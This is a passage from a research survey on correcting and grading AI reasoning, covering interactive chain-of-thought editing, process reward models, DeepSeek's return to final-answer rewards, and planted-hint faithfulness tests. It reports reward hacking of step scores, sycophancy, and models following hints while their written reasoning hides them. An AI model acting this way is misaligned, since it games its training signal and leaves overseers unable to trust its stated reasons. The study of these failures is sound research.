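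Eight people from the researchers' own organisation then taught TeachMe. They took 19 minutes on average to work through five questions it had answered wrongly, each based on a different scientific fact, and needed 2.7 actions per question. They mostly supplied missing or new facts (61% of actions) and seldom marked a statement as false (12%).

Accuracy rose from 38% to 55% on 26 other questions that relied on the same five facts. This shows that a correction can carry over to a differently worded problem, but not that the system improved in general. Everyone who taught TeachMe saw its arguments, so it is unclear how much the arguments helped people choose their corrections. Corrections could also introduce errors. One user's fact, that animals can navigate by magnetic patterns, helped with a question about how birds find places, but it also made TeachMe answer penguins instead of salmon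 when asked which animal uses gills.

### Editing a chain of thought

TeachMe's arguments were usually a couple of sentences long. Later reasoning models write much more before they answer. *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents Hippo, a program designed to make such text easier to correct. Hippo uses GPT-4o to arrange the chain of thought of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, as a tree of topics and subtopics. Users can edit, delete or regenerate any part of the tree, and add new parts.

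Hippo also pauses when the reasoning contains an assumption that the user could confirm or correct. If someone asks where to travel in the spring and the reasoning turns to cheap options, Hippo asks about the budget. An early version paused at every part of the tree, which demanded too much attention. When the user has finished, Hippo puts the edited text back between the markers that enclose DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and the model writes its answer from there. The correction is therefore part of the input for only that answer and does not change the model itself.

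Sixteen people tried both Hippo and a plain version that showed the reasoning as ordinary text, which they could also edit. They asked for advice on two dilemmas, one about parents who could no longer manage their money and one about a friend who kept eating the user's food. They then rated each version from 1 to 7.

| Average rating | Plain text | Hippo | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the reasoning | 4.19 | 5.75 | 0.003 |
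| Making sense of its topics | 5.19 | 6.44 | 0.004 |
| Helpful layout | 3.44 | 6.00 | 0.009 |
| Awareness of assumptions | 4.69 | 6.25 | 0.012 |
| Confidence in one's decision | 5.06 | 6.06 | 0.049 |
| Willingness to use it in future | 4.00 | 5.25 | 0.089 |
| Useful insights | 5.38 | 6.06 | 0.135 |
| Satisfaction with the answer | 5.50 | 6.06 | 0.147 |
| Caution in reading the answer | 3.56 | 4.31 | 0.267 |

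Hippo clearly gave people a stronger sense of control. The gain in confidence is doubtful, because one p-value just below 0.05 among nine ratings could easily arise by chance. A strict correction for nine tests would leave only the first two differences significant.

These figures all describe what people felt. The dilemmas had no correct answers, and Pang and colleagues say they did not systematically analyse how the model behaved after an edit. One participant wrote that the friend tended to "gaslight", and was pleased to find advice about gaslighting in the answer. This suggests the edit had an effect, but the same remark in an ordinary follow-up message might have worked as well. Hippo also highlights the parts of the tree that match each sentence of the answer. GPT-4o chooses these matches by meaning, so they do not show that those parts of the tree caused the model to write the sentence.

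People rarely changed the reasoning unless Hippo prompted them with a question. One participant saw no need to edit the reasoning because it seemed sensible. This is a problem for any method that relies on people to object, since they have little reason to object to plausible text, whether or not it is faithful.

### Finding the wrong step

Mathematics problems have correct answers, so researchers can measure whether a better display helps people notice mistakes. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) showed each student ten worked solutions to school mathematics problems in one of four formats. Students judged whether each solution was correct and, if not, named the step with the error. One solution was correct, and each of the other nine contained a different kind of planted error, such as a miscalculation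 or a missing step. The results cover 125 students.

| Format | Correct verdicts | Wrong step found | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Text revealed step by step, with colours | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Lines of pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph of linked steps | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

All three interactive formats did significantly better than plain text on both measures of accuracy. They did not differ significantly from each other in their verdicts, and no two formats differed significantly in time. (The paper gives the same overall test statistic for verdicts, error location and time, so at least two of the three are probably copying errors.)

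The verdicts are a weak measure, because a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, more than any group's average. Each student saw only one correct solution, so the experiment also provides little evidence about false alarms. Finding the wrong step is a better measure, because the solutions had four to seven steps and guessing would have succeeded at most a quarter of the time.

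The layout of a text can therefore make its errors much easier to find, which helps a student checking homework and presumably also people paid to label the steps of model solutions. But the students were judging whether the reasoning was correct, and someone who wants to change a model's answer also has to know which steps the model used.

### Which step mattered?

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell. They treated each sentence of a chain of thought as a step, removed one earlier step and had the model write the next step again. In symbols, a target step depends on an earlier step c if

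M(q, S) ≉ M(q, S without c),

where q is the question, S is all the steps before the target, M gives the next sentence the model writes, and ≉ means that the two sentences differ in meaning. The researchers turned off random sampling, so only the removal could change the result. Another language model rated how similar the two sentences were from 0 to 10. Ratings of 2 or below counted as a change and ratings of 8 or above as no change, and the researchers left out the cases in between.

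One problem asks how far James runs in a week if he does three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The target step is "Each sprint is 60 meters." Removing the earlier sentence that restates the problem, including the 60 metres, made no difference, though a reader might suppose that the step depends on it. But removing "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" made the model begin with "So first, maybe I should find" instead.

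Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 questions of this kind. Each question offered four earlier steps, only one of which affected the target, and showed the start of the altered sentence as a hint. Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody reached 50%. The most popular answer was correct on only 40% of the questions. People who took longer did no better, and neither did those with a scientific background or more experience of AI. Accuracy was 37.8% on texts by DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9%, below chance, on texts by another open model, Qwen3-32B.

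Levy and colleagues conclude that people should not take reasoning text at face value, but their test is narrower than it may seem. Removing the restated problem made no difference in James's case, probably because the model could still read the 60 metres in the question. Removing one step at a time will miss the effect of any information that appears twice. The test also measures changes to the next sentence, not to the answer. In another problem, removing "Let me calculate 25% of 16" changed "So, 16 divided by 4 is 4" into the start of a multiplication by 0.25, which is another way to do the same calculation.

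People did better in a small study that asked about the final answer. In *GPO* (2025), 50 students read five chains of thought and chose the step most critical to the answer from four options. One option was the step the paper's method had marked as critical, and the other three were random. Depending on the problem, between 44% and 88% of the students chose the method's step. Five problems are too few to be conclusive, and a random step may be easy to rule out.

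Language models also have this difficulty when they read the reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measures a step's importance by how much adding it raises the likelihood of the final answer. Language models that judged importance from the text alone could not precisely identify the steps that mattered. A person or program correcting a chain of thought may therefore correct a false sentence that has no effect on the answer and miss a harmless-looking one that does.

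### Training models to use corrections

A person can say what is wrong in an ordinary message and leave the revision to the model, without choosing a step. This works only if the model takes the message into account. In *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026) found that strong models often failed to do so on hard problems. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, received precise mathematical corrections and repeated the same wrong answer twice.

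The Google DeepMind researchers trained the model on conversations between a student and a teacher. The same model can play both roles, but the teacher also sees the solution and gives hints without revealing it. Training rewards the student if it reaches the correct answer within a fixed number of turns. After training on mathematics alone, the model also made better use of a teacher's hints on other tasks. Its average score on three sets of visual, programming and language puzzles rose from 31.9 to 38.9, while ordinary training on single answers left the average unchanged.

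Klissarov and colleagues ask whether such training could also encourage sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. The worry is reasonable because the teacher always had the solution, so the student had little chance to learn when to reject a correction. They also point out that although the model gets better at accepting corrections in general, it loses each particular correction when the conversation ends.

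### Corrections kept in memory

TeachMe stores corrections outside the model. AI agents that work for the same person over many sessions now often have such a memory, but storing a correction does not guarantee better behaviour. In *TellOnce* (2026), agents using a memory system called Mem0 still violated 57.5% of the applicable preferences that users had taught them. The paper calls this an access–compliance gap, because agents may repeat a mistake even when the relevant feedback is available to them. TeachMe's forced premises were an early way to address this problem.

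Newer systems turn each correction into a rule that states when it applies. *Decision Context* (2026) inserts these rules at the points where an agent makes the relevant decision. Agents complied in 95% of cases, compared with 12–15% for systems that store facts and 34–49% for systems that store procedures. The researchers designed the 71-scenario benchmark themselves, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere.

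A memory also preserves mistakes. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) studies agents that go along with a user's claim, save it in their notes and rely on it in later conversations. Editing the notes worked better than retracting the claim in conversation. Two turns of editing reduced the rate of later failures from 35.3% to 29.9% in one agent and from 36.5% to 30.9% in another, even though about three quarters of the saved claims remained in the notes.

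### Corrections kept in the weights

The alternative is to change the model itself. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) wanted a model to learn from criticism so that its first answer to a new problem would be better, before it received any criticism of that answer. Rewarding the model for good answers both before and after a critique improved its first answers hardly more than training without critiques did, so they tried two other methods.

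In self-distillation, the model answers a question, receives a critique and writes a revised answer. Training then adjusts the probability of giving the revised answer to the original question, without the critique. The size of the adjustment depends on

A = R(revised answer) − average R(first answers),

where R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two of eight first answers are correct, a correct revision gets a weight of 0.75 and a wrong one −0.25. Comparing each revision with the other revisions would work less well. When a critique is so helpful that all eight revisions are correct, every weight would be zero and the model would learn nothing from them. The second method, feedback modelling, trains the model to predict the critique itself.

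| Accuracy of first answers | Logic puzzles (Knights and Knaves) | Mathematics (MATH500) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.8% | 37.6% |
| Rewards only, one attempt | 37.3% | 52.6% |
| Rewards, with a critique and a second attempt | 35.2% | 52.3% |
| Self-distillation | 80.2% | 54.8% |
| Feedback modelling | 88.0% | 56.7% |

The content of the critiques mattered, since self-distillation did worse when the model learned only whether its answer was correct. But a much larger language model wrote the critiques, so the experiment does not show that people's corrections would help as much. The gains in mathematics were also small.

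Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, learn from what real users write next. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, the model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that the answer should have been one word. The method computes the probability of each word of the reply twice, with and without the complaint in view:

Aᵢ = log p(yᵢ | x, o, earlier words) − log p(yᵢ | x, earlier words).

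Here x is the conversation so far, yᵢ is the i-th word of the reply and o is the user's next message. With invented numbers, if the complaint lowers the probability of "water" from 0.60 to 0.03, A is −3.0, and training makes the word less likely in such replies. If the user changes the subject, the two probabilities are nearly equal and training hardly changes the model. The user does not have to find the faulty step, but the method depends on the model interpreting the complaint correctly.

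Training on 14,000 real conversations raised one model's score on an instruction-following test from 83.9% to 85.0%. A smaller model improved on that test but got slightly worse at hard mathematics and coding questions. With simulated users, a model trained with the method learned three compatible preferences one after another without losing the earlier ones. It could also unlearn a preference when the user's taste reversed.

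*Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) describes a system in which an agent draws a lesson from a failed task and trains it into a small set of additional weights. The agent can use these weights on its next attempt and keep them for later sessions.

Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method cannot distinguish a helpful correction from an attempt to manipulate the model. TeachMe's memory has the same weakness, but anyone can read the sentences in it and delete a false one. A bad lesson trained into a model's weights shows up only when the model's behaviour changes, and removing it takes more training.

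## Process supervision and the grading of each step

People can correct a model's written reasoning by marking which steps are wrong, without rewriting it. Process supervision trains on a judgement of each step, while outcome supervision uses only a judgement of the final answer. Most research on the two has used mathematics, where a program can check the answers and people can usually agree on whether a step is valid.

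Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, gave annotators a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to find the first step with a major mistake, meaning a step that was false or that the model would have to undo to reach the right solution. Steps before the mistake counted as correct, and that step and all later ones as incorrect. After cleaning the data, the researchers had 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

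In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people give each step of a solution one of three labels. A positive step is correct, reasonable and easy to verify, and it moves the solution forward. A neutral step is acceptable but makes no progress, and any other step is negative. In the main phase, the labelers stopped at the first negative step and went on to another solution. They could see the correct final answer but not a reference solution, because seeing one might have biased them towards a particular method. Only people who agreed with the researchers at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions could take part.

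### From labels to a score

The labels train a reward model, usually a language model adapted to give scores. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines the two kinds as

p = ORM(q, x) and pₜ = PRM(q, x₁, …, xₜ).

The outcome reward model (ORM) takes a problem q and a whole solution x, and estimates the probability that the final answer is correct. The process reward model (PRM) takes the solution up to step t and estimates the probability that this step is correct. Lightman and colleagues score a whole solution by multiplying the step probabilities to estimate the probability that every step is correct.

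Suppose a model has to simplify 1.6/6.4 and writes:

1. Multiply the top and bottom by 10 to get 16/64.
2. Cancel the 6 that appears in both numbers, which leaves 1/4.
3. This is in its lowest terms, so the answer is 1/4.

The answer is right, but the second step is wrong. The same trick would wrongly turn 16/65 into 1/5. A valid solution would divide the original numerator and denominator by 16. The comparison below uses invented probabilities to show how a well-trained process reward model might score the two solutions.

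| | Cancelling the 6s | Dividing by 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Step 2 | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Step 3 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Process score (product) | 0.04 | 0.94 |
| Outcome label | 1 | 1 |

The labels also push the reward models' scores in opposite directions during training. Suppose both models initially give the cancelling step a score of 0.80. Under outcome supervision, the target is "correct" throughout the solution because the final answer is right. The loss at this step is −log 0.80, or 0.22, and it shrinks as the score rises. Under process supervision, the target is "incorrect", so the loss is −log 0.20, or 1.61, and it shrinks only if the score falls.

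A trained reward model has two main uses. It can rank solutions, with a program picking the highest-scoring of many attempts without changing the language model that wrote them. Its score can also serve as a reward in reinforcement learning, which makes the language model more likely to write high-scoring text in future. Rewarding the final answer would strengthen both ways of simplifying the fraction, while rewarding the process score would strengthen almost only the valid one.

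Uesato and colleagues used process scores as a reward in this way. Their model wrote 96 candidates for each step, a program kept the highest-scoring one, and the model continued from there. The researchers then trained the model to imitate the finished solutions.

### Right answers with wrong steps

Uesato and colleagues tested a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They measured how often the final answer was wrong, and also the trace error, which is the share of solutions with a correct final answer that contain at least one wrong step. Checking only the final answer would miss these errors. In the table, "majority vote" means choosing the most common answer among 96 attempts.

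| How the model was trained | How a solution was chosen | Wrong final answers | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Rewards for final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
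| Imitation, then rewards from the process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |
| Imitation, then rewards from the outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |

The first two models gave about the same number of wrong answers, but the one trained only on final answers had a much higher trace error. One of its solutions correctly found that a man uses 12 face masks every two days, after stating that "there are 2 days in a day". Its trace error of 19.8% is imprecise, as are the others, because annotators often disagreed. It would be 7.9% counting only mistakes that both annotators marked, and 31.7% counting those that either marked. But the third and fourth rows show the same pattern, which makes it more credible.

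Surprisingly, the outcome reward model's scores matched the human step labels 85% of the time and the outcome labels only 77% of the time, even though it had learned only from final answers. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the model found it easier to recognise a correct step than to work out the answer. They warn that this result may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers. With the horse classifier, by contrast, relying on the source tag was a bad reason that regularly gave the right label.

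### PRM800K

Lightman and colleagues used harder problems, from a collection called MATH, and many more labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. A model fine-tuned from GPT-4 wrote the solutions.

The researchers chose solutions to label that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current process reward model, because labels on obviously bad solutions would have taught the model little. They called these convincing wrong-answer solutions. The reward model must have misjudged at least one step in each, so this method finds confident mistakes, which the uncertainty rules used with CAIPI could miss. In a simulation, random selection needed about 2.6 times as much data to reach the same accuracy.

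It also meant that people saw few solutions like the one that cancelled the 6s. In the main phase, only 13.2% of the labelled solutions reached the right answer. The reward model had to learn mostly from bad steps in failed solutions and then recognise similar steps in successful ones.

Lightman and colleagues' main test was to choose the best of 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems. They ran another test with 100 solutions to each of 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams.

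| How a solution was chosen | MATH problems solved | Exam questions solved |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 69.6% | 61.3% |
| Outcome reward model | 72.4% | 63.8% |
| Process reward model | 78.2% | 72.9% |

On the MATH problems, the process reward model's advantage over the outcome reward model grew with the number of solutions to choose from. But the two models had been trained on different solutions, and the outcome model's training set was more than ten times larger. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a fairer comparison by training smaller models on identical solutions, using the large process reward model instead of people to supply the labels. Process supervision performed best at every training set size.

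Outcome supervision improved when the large model marked a solution as correct only if every step passed, instead of checking just the final answer. The researchers attribute this gain to no longer mislabeling solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. Process labels still did better, which they attribute to the reward model learning where the error is in a long solution, rather than only that there is one.

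"Let's Verify Step by Step" suggests why Uesato and colleagues found so little difference in final answers between process and outcome supervision. In its smaller-scale results, a little process supervision performed about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, and the advantage of process supervision appeared as the number of process labels increased.

The 78.2% figure counts correct final answers, so it doesn't measure how many of the chosen solutions had valid steps. The reward model also missed some errors. One problem asks how likely two bags are to end up with the same contents after Alice puts a random ball into Bob's bag and Bob then puts one into hers. The solution counted five ways for this to happen, but it overlooked that Bob has two balls of the matching colour to choose from, so it gave 1/6 instead of 1/3.

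The human labels did not change the model that wrote the solutions, because Lightman and colleagues deliberately left out reinforcement learning. They used the labels to train a separate reward model, which chose among the solutions. In *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, OpenAI nevertheless hoped that the method would prove "both more performant and more aligned" than outcome supervision if the results held outside mathematics.

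### DeepSeek and the return to final answers

Paying people to label steps is expensive, so researchers looked for ways to automate it. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a common method, in which a model continues the solution N times from a given step and the step's label is

rₜ = (number of continuations that reach the right answer) / N.

This works badly for the fraction. Once the solution has cancelled the 6s to get 1/4, nearly every continuation will give 1/4, which is correct, so the wrong step gets a label close to 1. The label measures how likely a step is to lead to the right answer, not whether the step itself is correct.

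In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had tried step rewards in large-scale reinforcement learning and given them up. Its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists three difficulties:

- It is hard to define a single step in reasoning of a general kind.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labelling doesn't scale.
- A reward model invites reward hacking, in which training finds ways to raise the score without improving what the score is meant to measure. Retraining the reward model to prevent this takes more computation.

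The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) had already favoured fixed rules for checking answers because they are hard to manipulate. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first model in the R1 project, the reward depended only on whether the final answer was right and the output had the required format. During training, its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek still found process reward models good at ranking solutions, and cautioned that its failure to make them work as rewards did not prove it was impossible.

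A model can hack a step reward by writing more steps. If the reward is the sum of the step scores, the flawed solution in the fraction example gets 1.94 and the valid one gets 2.94. Adding two trivial steps that score 0.99 each would raise the flawed solution's reward to 3.92, above that of the valid one. *Stop Summation* (2025), which analyses cases of reward hacking and training collapse, argues for using the lowest step score instead. The flawed solution's lowest score would stay at 0.05 however many such steps the model added. Changing the formula does not remove errors in the step scores, though. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly on step scores can exploit systematic quirks in the reward model.

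Step judges also became less useful for ranking solutions as the models they judged improved. *Is PRM Necessary?* (2025) found that separate process reward models gave DeepSeek-R1 and another reasoning model little or no benefit, and sometimes did worse than a majority vote. The models did better when they scored their own solutions, but not reliably. On one competition problem, DeepSeek-R1 accepted 39 of its 64 solutions, and only 10 of those were correct.

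### Grading the reasoning again

Training on checkable final answers drove much of the progress that followed, but a proof has no final answer to check. Within a year, DeepSeek was grading reasoning again because, as *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) puts it, "correct answers don't guarantee correct reasoning".

Experts scored proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound apart from minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). A language model was then trained as a verifier, to list the problems in a proof and predict the expert's score. Its reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is the predicted score and s is the expert's. The verifier could itself be right for the wrong reasons under this reward, by predicting the right score for a flawed proof while listing errors that did not exist.

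Shao and colleagues closed the loophole with a second judge, trained to check whether the problems the verifier listed were real and justified its score. Multiplying the verifier's reward by this judge's score raised the average quality of the verifier's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, without reducing the accuracy of its predicted scores. However, the same judge measured that quality, so part of the gain could come from fitting the verifier to this judge. Corrected image classifiers had likewise looked best when evaluated with the explainer used to train them.

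The verifier's scores then served as the reward for training a model to write proofs. The model also learned to assess its own proofs and revise them accordingly. With a large amount of computation, it scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Experts checked the final proofs, so this result does not depend on the verifier's judgement. The verifier also avoids the need to define a step, because it scores a whole proof and identifies its faults.

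Another approach keeps the final-answer reward and adds a check of the reasoning. In *PRIME* (2026), this raised average accuracy from 37.1% to 41.7% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 43.2% to 47.1% for a 14-billion-parameter model. The paper attributes the gains to rewarding fewer lucky guesses.

These methods depend on how well the judge recognises a wrong step. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, tested 29 judges on 200 solutions to recent competition problems by three leading models of the time. Experts spent over 500 hours grading the 1,860 steps. A step had to be properly justified as well as true, and any step that followed from a mistake also counted as wrong. The score was

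F = 2ab / (a + b),

where a is the judge's accuracy on correct steps and b its accuracy on incorrect ones. A judge that approves everything has a b of zero and therefore scores zero.

On this measure GPT-5 scored 85.8%, compared with 35.5% for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a large open process reward model. Finding the first error was harder, and GPT-5 scored only 69.7%. The Qwen model scored 37.3% on that task, though it had scored 78.3% on ProcessBench, an older test with easier problems. Weaker judges failed mainly because they marked nearly every step as correct. Rewards from such a judge would be nearly the same for sound and flawed proofs.

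Newer models have since overtaken GPT-5, but *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) still describes finding the first error as difficult. It trains judges on solutions with planted errors, using a symbolic checker to control where each error occurs. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses no step labels. Its judge writes an assessment of a solution, then predicts whether the outcome is correct, and earns a reward only for the prediction. Checking the steps accurately should make the prediction more accurate. This holds where the outcome depends on valid steps, but a judge could correctly predict the outcome of the fraction example without flagging the cancelled 6s.

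Judges trained on mathematics may also fail on other tasks. *PRO-Step* (2026) tested two existing process reward models on questions that a model answers from retrieved documents. They often gave high scores to coherent reasoning that contained invented facts, because they assessed the logic without checking the documents. A judge trained to check both did better, so outside mathematics a grader needs the evidence as well as the reasoning.

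### Proofs that a program can check

Formal proof removes the need for a learned judge. The proof is written in a language with exact rules, each line follows by a named rule, and a program checks every line. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) gives a small example, a proof that A implies (B implies A):

1. Assume A.
2. Assume B as well.
3. A holds, by line 1.
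4. So B implies A, which ends the assumption made in line 2.

The last line ends the first assumption and gives the result. Cancelling the 6s would fail such a check because no rule of arithmetic permits it, even though the resulting equation is true. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that a learned judge can be gamed in the way final-answer checks were meant to prevent, while a programmed check tests a condition instead of predicting a label.

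Formal proof checking requires a person or a model to translate the problem and the argument into a formal language, and the checker cannot determine whether the formal statement is the one people wanted proved. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) takes an intermediate approach, in which a language model checks a proof block by block. This method found every error in about as many Hard2Verify proofs as its baseline did, and it did so in more papers than the baseline on a set of research papers.

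### Correct steps and steps the model relied on

A step label marks whether a statement is correct, but not whether the model relied on it to reach its answer. Suppose a model has seen 16/64 = 1/4 so often that it answers from memory, but writes out the division by 16 because solutions usually include it. Every step is correct and should get a positive label, even though the model would have given the same answer without the steps.

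Better labels would not solve this, because the reward model's score pₜ depends only on the problem and the text. Two models that write the same solution get the same score, even if one calculated the answer and the other had memorized it. A formal proof checker has the same limitation, since it also checks only the text. The gradient penalty on image classifiers at least acted on a quantity computed from the model.

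Uesato and colleagues recognised this limit in 2022. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati raised a similar doubt about DeepSeek's models in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, arguing that people read too much humanlike thinking into their outputs. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a score that tests whether changes to pivotal steps affect the answer.

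As with explain-then-predict, rewarding correct steps can still improve the answers if the model uses those steps to reach them. The higher accuracy in *PRIME* is consistent with this, but it could also come from changes inside the model that the written steps don't describe.

This concern has a good answer in mathematics. When the steps are themselves the proof, it doesn't matter how the model found them, because the theorem is true if every step is valid. Something similar applies when the steps are actions, such as sending a message or making a payment, because the grader is judging what the model did, not its account of why.

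A valid proof establishes the theorem, but if the model recalled it from memory, it is weak evidence that the model can prove the next one. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) criticises tests that grade only final answers because memorisation can earn full marks. A memorised proof could also earn full marks under step-by-step grading.

Most reasoning is also not proof. A model might refuse a loan and write that the applicant has a low income and a short credit history. Both statements can be true and relevant without determining the decision, which may have depended on the applicant's gender. A grader who checked each sentence would find no errors, but would still have to judge separately whether the account is honest.

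## Planted hints and what the written reasoning leaves out

Someone who reads a model's reasons for refusing a loan cannot tell whether the applicant's gender affected the decision. An experimenter can find out by including the gender in some prompts and leaving it out of others. The planted-hint test does the same with exam questions. Researchers add a clue to some prompts, check whether the model uses it, and then check whether the model's explanation reveals it. The clue is the textual counterpart of the grey squares in Decoy MNIST.

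In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) give the example of a model asked which culture, once known as the temple-mound builders, lived mainly on maize and squash. Without a hint, the model correctly answers "Mississippian". When told that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is "Hohokam", it switches. In one response, the model admits the influence, noting that Mississippian seems to fit best but that the professor chose Hohokam. In another, it states only that the Hohokam built temple mounds and grew maize and squash, which reads better but leaves out the reason for the switch.

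### Measuring disclosure

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, defines two rates:

influence rate = switches to the hinted answer / all hinted runs

disclosure rate = switches whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / switches to the hinted answer

Young calls the second one the faithfulness rate, but it covers only one aspect of faithfulness. The following invented counts are for 1,000 four-option questions in which the hint always points to an option the model did not choose at first.

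| Result with the hint | Questions |
|---|---|
| Same answer as before | 710 |
| Hinted answer, hint acknowledged | 80 |
| Hinted answer, hint not acknowledged | 150 |
| One of the other two options | 60 |

The influence rate is 230/1,000, or 23%, and the disclosure rate is 80/230, or 35%. But models also change their answers by chance. Chua and Evans found that this happened about 1–5% of the time in their tests. In the example, the two unhinted options attracted 30 switches each, so about 30 of the switches to the hinted option were probably accidental too. The model had nothing to disclose in those cases. With d disclosures, s switches to the hinted answer, u switches to other options and n options per question, the corrected rate is

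d / (s − u/(n − 2)) = 80 / (230 − 30) = 40%.

This assumes that accidental switches fall evenly on all the options, which is often untrue when the hint is correct. The evaluation group METR demonstrated the problem in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the same 198 hard science questions twice, with no hint either time. The model got 52 questions wrong the first time, and it got 16 of those right the second time.

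Suppose a model gets 300 questions wrong and then receives correct hints. It switches to the hinted answer 180 times, and it would have made 90 of those switches without the hint. It acknowledges the hint in 60 of the 180 cases. If only 20 switches go to the other two options, the correction subtracts 10 from 180 and gives a disclosure rate of 60/170, or 35%. The true rate is 60/90, or 67%.

A better design prevents most accidental matches. METR used mathematics problems with whole-number answers and kept only those the model had failed on all ten attempts. *CRoS* (2026) uses hints that point to wrong answers on open-ended questions the model had answered correctly.

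A low disclosure rate also matters less if the model rarely follows hints. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) therefore multiplies the share of answers that follow a cue by the share of those that do not disclose it. In the example, this is 0.23 × (1 − 0.35), or about 0.15, which corresponds to the 150 questions in the third row.

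### Biased prompts and altered reasoning

Turpin and colleagues introduced the test in 2023 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models worked examples that favoured a particular answer, for instance by always placing the correct option in the same position. The models' answers followed the pattern, but their written reasoning gave other reasons. A forum post, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, treats this as evidence against the idea that the question determines the reasoning and the reasoning alone determines the answer.

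Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, left the question alone and altered the reasoning. Their main model had 175 billion parameters and usually wrote about four sentences before answering. They cut its reasoning short after each sentence and asked for an answer at that point. If the answer was already settled, the remaining sentences could not have affected it. *LIFT* (2025) expresses the same idea in probabilities:

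sᵢ = log p(a | q, r₁, …, rₙ) − log p(a | q, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁).

Here q is the question, a is the answer and r₁ to rₙ are the steps. If removing step 3 and everything after it lowers the probability of the answer from 0.90 to 0.45, s₃ is 0.69. If the probability falls only to 0.88, s₃ is 0.02, and removing those steps made almost no difference.

In a second test, Lanham and colleagues inserted a mistake into the model's written reasoning and let the model continue. One problem asked for 24% of 30%, which is 7.2%. The model was clearly using its written steps, because when they changed 24% to 20%, it calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

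The table summarises both tests on four of the eight tasks. A score of 0 means the answer never changed, and higher scores mean the answer depended more on the reasoning.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Score when cut short | Score with a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic questions (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
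| Text completion (HellaSwag) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Easy school science (ARC) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The model relied on its reasoning most in algebra, where it did badly when it answered without reasoning. It could already answer easy science questions without it. But relying on the reasoning did not always make the model more accurate, since its answers to logic questions depended on the reasoning and hardly improved.

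Larger models often relied less on their reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter model. On addition problems, reliance fell as the models got larger and the problems got easier. This probably reflects ability more than honesty, because a model that can do a sum in one step has less need for written working. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* later re-examined the finding on other models.

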